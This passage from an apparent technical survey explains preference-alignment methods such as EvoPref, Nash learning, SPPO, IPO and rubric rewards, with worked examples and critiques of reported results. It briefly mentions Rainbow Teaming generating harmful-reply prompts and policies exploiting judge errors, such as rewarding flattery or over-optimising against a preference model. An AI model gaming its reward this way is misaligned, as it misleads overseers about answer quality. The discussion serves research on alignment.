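EvoPref selects adapters with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for several objectives. NSGA-II first sorts the population into fronts, starting with every model that no other model dominates. It sets those models aside, forms the next front from the models that no other remaining model dominates, and repeats until every model belongs to a front. The table shows an example with six models and two scores.

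| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | Infinite |
| Q | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.07 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.86 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 | Infinite |
| T | 0.65 | 0.75 | 2 | Infinite |
| U | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3 | Infinite |

The crowding distance measures how different a model's scores are from those of its neighbours on the same front. For each score, the algorithm takes the gap between the model's two neighbours, divides it by the range of that score across the front, and adds up the results. Q's neighbours, P and R, differ by 0.20 on both scores, and the ranges are 0.40 and 0.35, so Q's distance is 0.50 + 0.57 = 1.07. The algorithm gives models at the ends of a front an infinite distance, which helps keep them in the population.

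To choose a parent, EvoPref draws two adapters and keeps the one on the better front. If both are on the same front, it keeps the one with the larger crowding distance. R would beat Q because Q is almost a copy of P. Selection by a weighted sum has no such rule, so it could fill the population with near-copies of one good model.

EvoPref then creates new adapters by randomly changing the parents. In 30% of cases, it also blends an adapter with one from an archive of earlier adapters. The archive is a grid of 1,000 cells, with ten levels for each of the three scores. An adapter that scores 0.83, 0.91 and 0.52 belongs in cell (8, 9, 5), and replaces the adapter already there only if it dominates it. The archive preserves unusual trade-offs that the current population has lost.

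The blending step averages the two thin matrices of each adapter separately, which keeps the child as small as its parents. But the product of two averages generally differs from the average of two products. For example, 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) both equal 6, but averaging the factors first gives 0 × 0. Two adapters that change the model in the same way could produce a child that doesn't change it at all. Blending still helped on average in the experiments.

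### What EvoPref achieved

Guo and colleagues gave each method the same computing time and repeated each experiment 30 times. Their main measure was preference coverage, the number of prompt groups, out of 50, with accuracy above 60%. They compared EvoPref with DPO and ORPO, which train on preference labels by gradient descent without a separate reward model. They also compared it with CMA-ES on a weighted sum of the three scores, and with MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA, two other evolutionary algorithms for several objectives. RewardBench measures agreement with known preferences. All figures are medians.

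| Method | Preference coverage | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| CMA-ES, weighted sum | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | 76.9% | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| EvoPref without blending | 79.0% | 74.7% |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Random variant | 68.8% | 71.3% |

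EvoPref's coverage was 12.5 points higher than ORPO's, while their RewardBench scores were almost equal. EvoPref's answers closely followed a template for 11.0% of prompts, compared with 20.6% for ORPO.

The lower rows suggest that keeping several scores is not enough. Without crowding distance, EvoPref's coverage fell to ORPO's level, below that of CMA-ES with a single score. Removing the archive reduced coverage almost as much. However, the archive is also the set of models that EvoPref returns, so some of that fall could come from having fewer models.

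The main weakness in the comparison is that EvoPref returned an average of 187 adapters, whereas DPO, ORPO and CMA-ES each returned one model. If a group of prompts counts as covered when any adapter passes, a large archive has an advantage even if its adapters have learned nothing useful. Guo and colleagues set the 60% threshold so that a model guessing at random would pass less than 5% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, at least one of 100 independent guessers would pass 99.4% of the time. Real adapters resemble one another, so the advantage would be smaller, but a fair test would still pool an equal number of models from each method.

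The random variant had slightly higher coverage than DPO despite a much lower RewardBench score, so high coverage doesn't necessarily come from learning preferences well. The median coverage of 82.5% must also involve some additional averaging. With 50 groups, each run's coverage is a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 runs would be a whole-number percentage.

Guo and colleagues also offer a formula for the least coverage to expect, based on the number of new adapters and the number of cells in the archive. For 32 adapters, 50 generations, 1,000 cells and about four cells per type of preference, it gives

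$$1-e^{-(32\times 50)/(1000\times 4)} = 1-e^{-0.4} \approx 0.33$$

They report the result as 0.80 and describe it as consistent with the experiment. The observed coverage is compatible with a minimum of 33%, but that is weak evidence for the theory.

Some of the other measures overlap with EvoPref's training scores. Llama Guard was used to score harmlessness during the search and safety in the final evaluation, where EvoPref reached 91.2% and ORPO 89.7%. The final TruthfulQA test had 817 questions, including the 100 used for fitness. EvoPref led ORPO by 1.8 points, or about 15 questions, and that whole lead could have come from the 100 it trained on. Testing on only the other 717 would show whether EvoPref still leads on questions it wasn't trained on.

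Two tests on new prompts are more encouraging. On 500 real user requests from WildChat, EvoPref's coverage was 79.8%, against 67.1% for ORPO. On HarmBench, whose prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers, a single adapter selected for safety gave safe replies 91.2% of the time, against 86.4% for ORPO. This adapter scored 74.8% on RewardBench, so its extra safety came with little loss on that measure. But the WildChat result still compares an archive with one model, and no humans judged the answers in any of these tests.

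EvoPref scored 409,600 answers (256 prompts for each of 32 adapters in each of 50 generations), nearly three times as many as the ESSA run on HelpSteer2. All adapters in a generation answered the same prompts, which removes one source of noise.

EvoPref searches for trade-offs between helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but many disagreements between users are about other things. One user wants 50 words about a necklace and another wants 350, and both answers could get the same EvoPref scores on all three objectives. Its archive might contain adapters that write answers of different lengths, but its selection rule isn't designed to preserve that difference.

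### Blending models after training

Evolving a population is one way to offer several trade-offs. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes training a separate model on each reward, all from the same starting point, and then averaging their parameters. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of two such models, the blend is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$$

A developer can adjust the balance without further training by varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With three rewards, three training runs provide a continuous range of models.

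Averaging the parameters of two models trained on different scores can give a better compromise than choosing between the models at random. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its helpfulness is $1-\theta^2$ and its harmlessness is $1-(1-\theta)^2$. Training on helpfulness alone leads to $\theta = 0$, with a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of 0. Training on harmlessness alone leads to $\theta = 1$, which reverses the scores. Averaging their parameters gives $\theta = 0.5$, where both scores are 0.75, whereas choosing between the two models at random would average 0.5 on each.

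The blend does well here because both scores change smoothly between the two models. If performance dropped sharply between them, the blend could be worse than either model. Such a drop is less likely when the models share a starting point, and *Rewarded soups* reports good trade-offs on several large tasks.

Guo and colleagues argue that blending can't reach some parts of the Pareto front that evolution can. This is plausible, because blending two models explores only the straight line between them. But *EvoPref* doesn't directly compare its method with rewarded soups. That comparison would be fairer than the one with ORPO, because rewarded soups also offers many models.

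Blending also requires a separate reward for each thing people want. That is easy for helpfulness and harmlessness if the labels already distinguish them, but harder when the raters are anonymous and nobody knows which of them share tastes.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model could predict the range of scores that different people would give an answer, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach, called distributional preference learning, to address hidden context. The simplest version predicts an average and a standard deviation for each answer.

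Two replies to the man whose father has died could have the same average rating of 0.6, even if everyone would rate the first 0.6 while half would rate the second 1.0 and the other half 0.2. An ordinary reward model could score them equally, but a distributional model would show that the second reply divides people. The developer could then avoid it by ranking replies by their tenth percentile, which is 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Alternatively, the assistant could ask the man what sort of reply would help.

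The tenth percentile is still one number, and GRPO or ES would optimise it like any other reward, but the developer now decides explicitly how much to protect people who dislike an answer. The drawback is that a low percentile will often favour bland replies, because they rarely offend anyone.

The model also has to separate stable disagreement from random error. If raters' scores for an answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one person's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the stable part is

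$$\sqrt{0.5^2-0.3^2} = 0.4$$

This calculation requires some people to rate the same answer more than once. With only single comparisons, the predicted spread depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

This spread is different from the disagreement among the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues combined, which more data could reduce.

Separate predictions for each answer also don't show which users like which answers. Suppose half of all users like answer A and half like answer B. If the same users like both, offering both answers still leaves half the users unhappy, but if each half likes a different answer, offering both would please everyone. The predicted distributions are identical in the two cases, so a developer who wants to serve both groups needs to know which preferences the same users share.

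### Keeping the best answer of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for good solutions of different kinds. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides possible solutions into a grid by their features and keeps the best one found in each cell. These can be features that aren't good or bad in themselves, such as length or tone. EvoPref also uses a grid, but its cells represent different levels of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

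Suppose the best long answer to the question about the necklaces scores 0.8 and the best short one scores 0.7. An ordinary search would discard the short answer, but MAP-Elites would keep both because it compares short answers only with other short answers. The score still measures quality, but it no longer needs to reflect how long an answer people prefer.

With AI feedback, a language model can write variations on the stored answers, decide which cell each belongs in and score its quality. With human feedback, people can compare answers, for example by saying which of two is more like a third. A model trained on these judgements can learn which differences people notice, so the developer doesn't have to choose all the features in advance.

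Guo and colleagues cite Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to find varied prompts that provoke harmful replies from language models. More than 90% of its attacks succeeded. This is a favourable case for MAP-Elites because a tester can use every prompt in the collection and doesn't need to choose one for each user.

The grid grows quickly as the developer adds features. Five features with ten levels each produce 100,000 cells, and each cell needs at least one good answer. The search can also exploit errors in the quality score within every cell. If a judge model overrates flattery, MAP-Elites could return flattering answers of different lengths and levels of formality.

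### Choosing for each user

With each of these methods, someone still has to choose a model, a value of $\lambda$, a percentile or a cell. If a developer makes one choice for everybody, the result is again a single trade-off, although it is now easier to see and change.

Users could choose a model themselves, but learning their preferences from feedback would be slow. If a user prefers one model's answers to another's 60% of the time, detecting this at two standard errors takes about 100 comparisons. Someone who gave feedback on 2% of conversations would need about 5,000 conversations to choose between two models, and EvoPref's archive had 187 models. Asking users what they want is quicker when they can describe it, as the woman who asked for brutal honesty about her short story did.

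Some choices also affect people other than the user. The adapters in EvoPref's archive that favoured helpfulness had harmlessness scores as low as 0.75, and a user with bad intentions could pick one of these. A developer could let users choose only among models that meet a minimum harmlessness score, but would have to decide what that minimum should be.

Guo and colleagues suggest using cautious adapters for sensitive questions and more direct ones for ordinary questions. A program then has to decide which questions are sensitive. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and the wording may not reveal which. Training that program would require feedback on its choices, including how serious each kind of mistake is.

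Vamplew and colleagues propose letting a human overseer choose the trade-off, partly because the engineers who build a system are rarely experts in ethics or law. The system would learn policies for many possible trade-offs, the overseer would review what happens in use, and the system could switch to another policy without retraining. The overseer would still have to decide how many unnecessary refusals to accept in order to prevent one harmful answer.

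## Using comparisons between answers as the fitness

No single score can represent the earlier cycle, in which majorities preferred a brief answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a clarifying question, and the question to the brief answer. Keeping several scores doesn't help if the developer then combines them into a ranking. Developers can instead train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the policy to win such comparisons.

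### A game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and outputs $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. It can output two thirds for each of the three pairs in the cycle, because its outputs don't have to come from differences between scores.

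The choice of training pairs also affects a preference model less than a Bradley-Terry model. In the short-story example, adding the wordy answer C reversed the Bradley-Terry order of the blunt answer A and the gentle answer B. An accurate preference model predicts a 60% preference for A over B with or without C. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that, with limited data, the preference model's accuracy still depends on which answers the developer compared.

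These probabilities don't yet determine what the policy should write. Munos and colleagues define the target with a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each player's payoff is the share of comparisons that their policy wins, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. The target is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. That win rate can't exceed 50%, because every policy wins 50% of the time against a copy of itself. A theorem von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that some policy reaches 50%. If both players choose this policy, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

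*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that, for a single prompt with a finite set of answers and no KL penalty, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The lottery is usually unique, but ties between answers can produce several.

Winning comparisons is a different goal from raising the average score, even if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. Suppose one policy writes answers that score 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 3. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3, but the second wins about 57% of comparisons, because a win counts the same however large the lead.

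### The lotteries for the earlier votes

In the short-story vote, the blunt answer beats each of the other two 60% of the time. A lottery that gives either of them any probability wins less than half its comparisons with a policy that always writes the blunt answer, so the maximal lottery gives the blunt answer all the probability.

In the cycle with three equal groups, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. Whichever answer an opponent chooses, the lottery draws the same answer a third of the time, one that beats it a third of the time and one that loses to it a third of the time. Its win rate is

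$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Now suppose the group that prefers the brief answer makes up 40% of people, and the groups that prefer the detailed answer and the question make up 30% each. The brief answer then beats the detailed one 70% of the time, the detailed one beats the question 70% of the time, and the question beats the brief answer 60% of the time. The lottery gives 40% to the brief answer, 20% to the detailed one and 40% to the question. These shares don't match the group sizes, and the question gets as large a share as the brief answer even though it has the lowest average win rate.

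The lottery also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If raters reliably choose their favourite, the lottery always picks A, although B has the higher average value.

People could produce a lottery like this without a preference model. *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2024) describes an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. A random voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, and the losing ball gets the winner's label. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random new label. The paper proves that the options chosen over time approximate a maximal lottery. The process works one comparison at a time, but an urn can't hold every possible reply to a message.

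### Which voting conditions the lottery meets

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists four conditions that maximal lotteries satisfy.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | An answer that beats every other answer gets all the probability | The blunt answer wins the short-story vote |
| Population consistency | A lottery that is maximal for two groups separately is maximal for both together | If novices and experts both produce a lottery that always picks A, the combined group does too |
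| Cloning consistency | Copies of one answer don't change the probabilities of the others | Ten rewordings of the brief answer share its one third |
| Composition consistency | Comparisons within a set of similar answers don't affect the answers outside it | A dispute about which rewording is best doesn't affect the detailed answer |

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population and composition consistency. It also proves that any rule that satisfies both population and cloning consistency must use chance.

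*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* states that the lottery satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". Whether a population prefers one lottery to another depends only on comparisons between the answers in those two lotteries. But removing an answer can change the odds between the remaining ones. In the equal cycle, the brief and detailed answers have the same probability. If the question is removed, the brief answer has a probability of 1. The population's preferences between lotteries can also form cycles. Arrow's theorem requires a group ranking without cycles, and the lottery avoids the theorem's impossibility result partly by dropping that requirement.

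Small changes in the population can also have large effects. If support for A over B falls from 51% to 49%, A's probability drops from 1 to 0. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows this sensitivity across different mixtures of language groups, and proposes lotteries that protect against the worst plausible mixture. Munos and colleagues describe the equilibrium as less sensitive than a reward model's choice, but their example is a cycle, where the probabilities change smoothly.

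Most training methods add a KL penalty, which smooths the change but weakens the guarantees. If a share $q$ of people prefer A to B, and these are the only two answers, the equilibrium with penalty weight $\tau$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{q - 1/2}{\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, 60% support gives A a probability of 73%. If the reference model writes A only 1% of the time, the same support raises A's probability from 1% to only 2.7%. The penalised equilibrium is therefore not Condorcet consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* credits Korkmaz with proving that the equilibrium keeps other properties, including population consistency and approximate resistance to strategic voting.

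### Nash learning

A policy can't solve this game by listing every possible answer, so Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium through training. For each prompt, the current policy writes an answer $y$ and an opponent writes $y'$. The preference model compares them, and the update changes the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$P(y \succ y') - \frac{1}{2} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

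For example, suppose $y$ has an 80% chance of winning, and the policy already generates it 2.7 times as often as the reference model. With $\tau = 0.1$, the weight is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the answer becomes more probable.

The simplest opponent is the current policy, but this kind of self-play can cycle between strategies. For example, a policy that mostly writes brief answers loses to clarifying questions, so it learns to ask them. Clarifying questions lose to detailed answers, which lose to brief ones. The average of the policies over time can approach the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps cycling, but a developer would have to store many old models to use that average.

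Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against a mixture of its current version and the reference model. The mixture's probabilities are proportional to $\pi^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$, so $\beta = 0$ means self-play and $\beta = 1$ means playing against the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself approaches the penalised equilibrium in a simplified setting where the algorithm can adjust every answer's probability directly. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps with $\tau = 0.1$ and about 800,000 with $\tau = 0.01$, so the guarantee becomes much weaker as the target gets closer to a pure maximal lottery.

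The method was tested on summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the SFT model it started from and a policy trained by ordinary RLHF.

| Opponent during training | Beat SFT model | Beat RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy ($\beta = 0$) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, $\beta = 0.125$ | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, $\beta = 0.5$ | 98.5% | 50.1% |
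| Mixture, $\beta = 0.75$ | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| SFT model ($\beta = 1$) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only against the SFT model beat it 94.3% of the time but lost badly to the RLHF policy. Once a policy beats a weak opponent nearly every time, it learns little from further comparisons with that opponent. The policy with $\beta = 0.125$ beat every other model in the comparison. However, Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods closely and say the experiment was not meant to establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF.

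### Self-play preference optimisation

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) (SPPO) uses the current policy as the opponent and trains in rounds. In each round, the policy $\pi_t$ writes several answers to every prompt, and a preference model compares them with one another. An answer's average win rate is an estimate of $P(y \succ \pi_t)$, its chance of beating the current policy. The ideal next policy is

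$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 1$, an answer that wins 70% of the time gains 22% in probability relative to one that wins 50%. A language model can't set these probabilities exactly, so training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes in its step-by-step account. The ½ stands in for a normalising constant that would take extra comparisons to estimate.

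SPPO needs prompts and a preference model but no human labels for the new answers. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five answers to 120 for sixteen. After several rounds, the policy can also move far from the answers on which the preference model is accurate. *RSPO* (2025) warns that this can cause over-optimisation, especially with PairRM, a commonly used preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. RSPO adds a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model.

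*S-SPPO* (2026) addresses a different problem, the preference model's uncalibrated margins. A minor difference in wording could produce a large margin between two answers that mean almost the same thing. *S-SPPO* adjusts the margin according to how similar the two answers are.

### Identity preference optimisation

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) originally used a fixed opponent, the policy $\mu$ that wrote the answers in the training data. It maximises the win rate against $\mu$ minus a KL penalty. For a labelled pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

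$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}{\pi(y^-)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}$$

Here $h$ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. If a share $q$ of raters prefer the first of two answers, the loss is lowest when training has raised that answer's log-odds over the other by $(q-1/2)/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, this is 2.5 for a 75–25 split and 5 for a unanimous vote. A Bradley-Terry loss would keep raising the log-odds for a unanimous pair, whereas IPO stops once they have risen by 5.

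If $\mu$ generates every answer equally often, comparing against this fixed opponent gives the Borda count again. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed drawing both answers from the current policy instead and labelling them with a preference model. They proved that this online version has the same solution as the penalised game of Munos and colleagues.

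The short-story vote shows how much the opponent matters. The table gives the solutions if the reference model and the fixed opponent both write each of the three answers equally often.

| Opponent | $\tau$ | Blunt (A) | Gentle (B) | Wordy copy (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all answers equally often | 0.1 | 33.1% | 64.6% | 2.3% |
| Current policy | 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Fixed, all answers equally often | 0.02 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
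| Current policy | 0.02 | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same raters, votes and loss function. Against the fixed opponent, the gentle answer gains from its easy wins over the wordy copy. As training goes on, the current policy rarely writes that copy, so those wins become rare and the gentle answer's 60–40 defeat by the blunt one decides the result.

The optimiser still receives a single number for each answer, but that number now depends on the opponent. If a match against itself counts as half a win, the gentle answer scores 63% against an even mixture of the three answers, 40% against a policy that is always blunt, and 100% against one that always writes the wordy copy. No fixed score could represent all of these results.

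Calandriello and colleagues compared methods of training a model to summarise text. The policy had 770 million parameters, and the preference model had 3 billion and was trained on 92,820 labelled comparisons. PaLM 2 judged the summaries. Online IPO beat reinforcement learning with a reward model in 79.1% of comparisons, Nash-MD in 62.1% and an online version of DPO in 60.8%. It performed as well as IPO-MD, a variant that mixes in the reference model as Nash-MD does.

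The 79.1% probably overstates the advantage over reinforcement learning, because the researchers chose the best settings and checkpoint for each of the other methods by testing them against the reinforcement learning policy. They had chosen that policy's own settings by testing it against the SFT model. They also say the results need to be confirmed on a general conversational assistant.

### EGGROLL-IPO

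Lamerton and colleagues apply this loss to evolution strategies (ES) in EGGROLL-IPO, which uses the online IPO loss as the scalar fitness in EGGROLL. Part of their motivation is political, because AI companies write the principles that their models follow, and gradient-based training makes it hard for outsiders to share the work of training. ES needs little communication between processors, so many people could contribute computing power, prompts and preferences to a shared model.

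The researchers compared the IPO fitness with a plain fitness of +1 or −1, using EGGROLL as the optimiser for both. They ran three controlled experiments, on cyclic preferences, independence of irrelevant alternatives and convergence when answers are whole sequences. They report that EGGROLL-IPO did better, but their abstract on the ICML website gives no model sizes, sample counts or margins, so the claim is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

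The source of the advantage is also unclear. The plain fitness reproduces the Borda count if each answer's opponents come equally from all the options. If they come from the current policy, it measures success in self-play and mainly lacks a KL penalty. Varying the opponents and the penalty separately could show which one matters.

Using the online IPO loss as the fitness in ES can also favour a worse policy. The online IPO gradient doesn't account for how changing the policy changes the answers it writes, but ES does if each variant writes its own answers. Suppose everybody prefers the first of two answers, the reference model writes both equally often and $\tau = 0.1$. Online IPO settles on a policy that writes the worse answer 0.7% of the time. But a policy's average loss on its own answers is lowest when it writes the worse answer about 20% of the time, because this creates more pairs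 with an obvious winner, and those pairs have a low loss.

A developer can avoid this by having the unperturbed model write all the answers. Each variant then only calculates how probable those answers are, which is enough to work out its loss. This would also reduce labelling, since 100 labelled pairs could provide the fitness of all 36 candidates in a generation of the ESSA run described earlier, instead of 3,600 scored answers. People could then supply the labels for a small run, although 100 noisy labels would still give a poor estimate of the best direction.

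*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, which shares an author with EGGROLL-IPO, describes similar experiments in more detail. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B to choose its favourite colour from red, green and blue. They generated 2,048 preference labels from imaginary voters, then trained one policy with PPO and another with SPO, a self-play method. With the five-voter pattern described earlier, PPO almost always answered red and SPO almost always answered blue, the majority's choice. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, PPO settled on one colour, while SPO gave each colour about a third of the time.

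These results confirm that the theory works in a language model when the preferences are simple and plentiful. Each pair of colours received about 680 labels, enough to measure a 60–40 split to within about 2 points. In open dialogue, almost every answer is new and most pairs get one label or none. The imaginary voters also never made mistakes, changed their minds or left without voting.

### Tournaments within a group

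GRPO already generates several answers to each prompt, so a judge model can compare these answers. In a round robin, each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. This estimates its win rate against the current policy, which makes GRPO a rough form of self-play. With eight answers, though, each has only seven opponents, so for an answer with a true win rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

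The technical report on Ling, a family of large language models from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a group contest of this sort called Group Arena Reward. Comparisons within a group are therefore used in large-scale training as well as in small experiments.

A round robin among eight answers takes 28 comparisons. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which trains models for role-play, instead divides the answers at random into pairs. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so eight answers need eight verdicts. A pair is left out of training if its two verdicts conflict. However, each answer's reward depends on a single opponent, so the second-best of eight has a one in seven chance of meeting the best and losing. Among winners, the shortest gets the largest reward, which discourages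 padding but also builds in a preference for brevity that some users don't share.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) falls between these two designs. It runs repeated tournaments among answers to long-form writing tasks, without comparing every pair. After one pass through the training data, its best version scored 52.28 overall, compared with 46.25 for ordinary pairwise comparison. After two passes, one of the tournament versions scored 55.04, compared with 50.57 for pairwise comparison.

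Developers can't use these rewards to see whether training is working. In a round robin, the average win rate is always 50%, even if every answer has improved. *Tournament-GRPO* warns that its reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, because the answers being compared keep changing. It relies on separate tests instead.

### Comparisons, instability and chance

The online IPO runs lasted 30,000 steps with batches of 32. If each prompt needs one comparison, that makes 960,000 comparisons. At two minutes per pair, people would need 32,000 hours to judge them all. A preference model can judge the pairs instead, but the policy can then exploit its errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's.

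The game also assumes that swapping the answers swaps their chances of winning. A judge that favours whichever answer it reads second violates this assumption. Checking both orders fixes the imbalance but requires twice as many judgements. Ties between equally good answers are less of a problem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is still a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

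Circling remains a risk with self-play. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) aims to make the latest policy converge without averaging earlier ones. An extragradient method takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the policy from its original position. In the cycle, a trial step towards clarifying questions would expose their weakness against detailed answers before the actual update. Each update requires an additional gradient evaluation.

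A maximal lottery may also give different answers to people who ask the same question. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that an even split reflects a divided population better than an arbitrary winner does. The split is fair across many conversations, but each user receives only one answer. In the equal cycle, whichever answer the lottery draws, two thirds of people would have preferred a particular alternative. Developers often make a model choose its most probable tokens to get consistent replies, which could turn an even lottery back into one arbitrary answer.

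Randomness in the answer is harmless if the question is about a favourite colour, but it is harder to defend if two people with the same symptoms ask whether to see a doctor and only one of them, by chance, receives the cautious reply.

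## Rubrics and written feedback

A comparison records which of two answers somebody prefers, but not why. A rubric lists some of the reasons in advance as written criteria, and a judge model grades each answer against them. A developer can add up the grades to get a reward, or train the policy on the judge's written comments instead.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide a judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes holistic rubrics, which produce one overall grade; analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities separately; and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Most of the training methods below use yes-or-no questions.

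Experts can write the rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations. This is expensive, so developers often have a language model write a separate rubric for each training prompt.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, sorts criteria into four classes with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. The table applies these weights to two answers to the message from the person whose sister has stopped replying. One answer suggests sending a short, friendly message and then waiting, while the other offers sympathy and asks what happened.

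| Criterion | Weight | Practical answer | Sympathetic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a way to get back in touch without putting pressure on the sister | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges that the silence hurts | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Asks what happened before the messages stopped | 0.3 (optional) | No | Yes |
| Claims to know why the sister is silent | 0.9 (pitfall) | No | No |

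Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical procedure for filling in such a table. The judge model receives the request, the answer and all the criteria together. For each criterion it writes an explanation, then "true" or "false". A criterion with several parts counts as true only if every part holds. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, with a minus sign for pitfalls, and $g_k$ is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", the reward is

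$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer therefore earns credit for each good quality it has and each pitfall it avoids. The practical answer scores (1.0 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.66, and the sympathetic one scores (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.66. GRPO gives them the same advantage, although only the practical answer meets the criterion labelled essential.

The judge's four verdicts differ between the two answers but add up to the same score. A developer could break the tie by changing a weight, but as with any weighted sum, this would favour one kind of answer for everybody.

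*Rubrics as Rewards* also tries a version without hand-picked weights, in which the judge reads the criteria and rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. The trade-off between advice and sympathy then depends on the judge, and the developer can no longer read it from a list of weights. A third version uses the same general criteria, such as conciseness, for every prompt and weights them equally.

### Do policies learn from rubrics?

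*Rubrics as Rewards* trained models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench. Later experiments with the same approach show that policies can learn from both kinds of rubric reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used the weighted formula to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. With a good judge, the model's score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations rose from 0.214 to 0.319 out of 1.

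The gains were smaller on everyday requests. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the 1-to-10 rating as a baseline and trained Qwen3-8B on 7,500 requests from WildChat users. The model's score on new requests rose from 78.1 to 79.2, and it also improved on four other benchmarks. The judge was the model's starting version, so a model can improve somewhat from its own reading of a rubric. However, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and graded the final answers.

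### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

A judge that grades each answer alone needs an absolute standard for what counts as good enough. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the judge compare two answers on each criterion.

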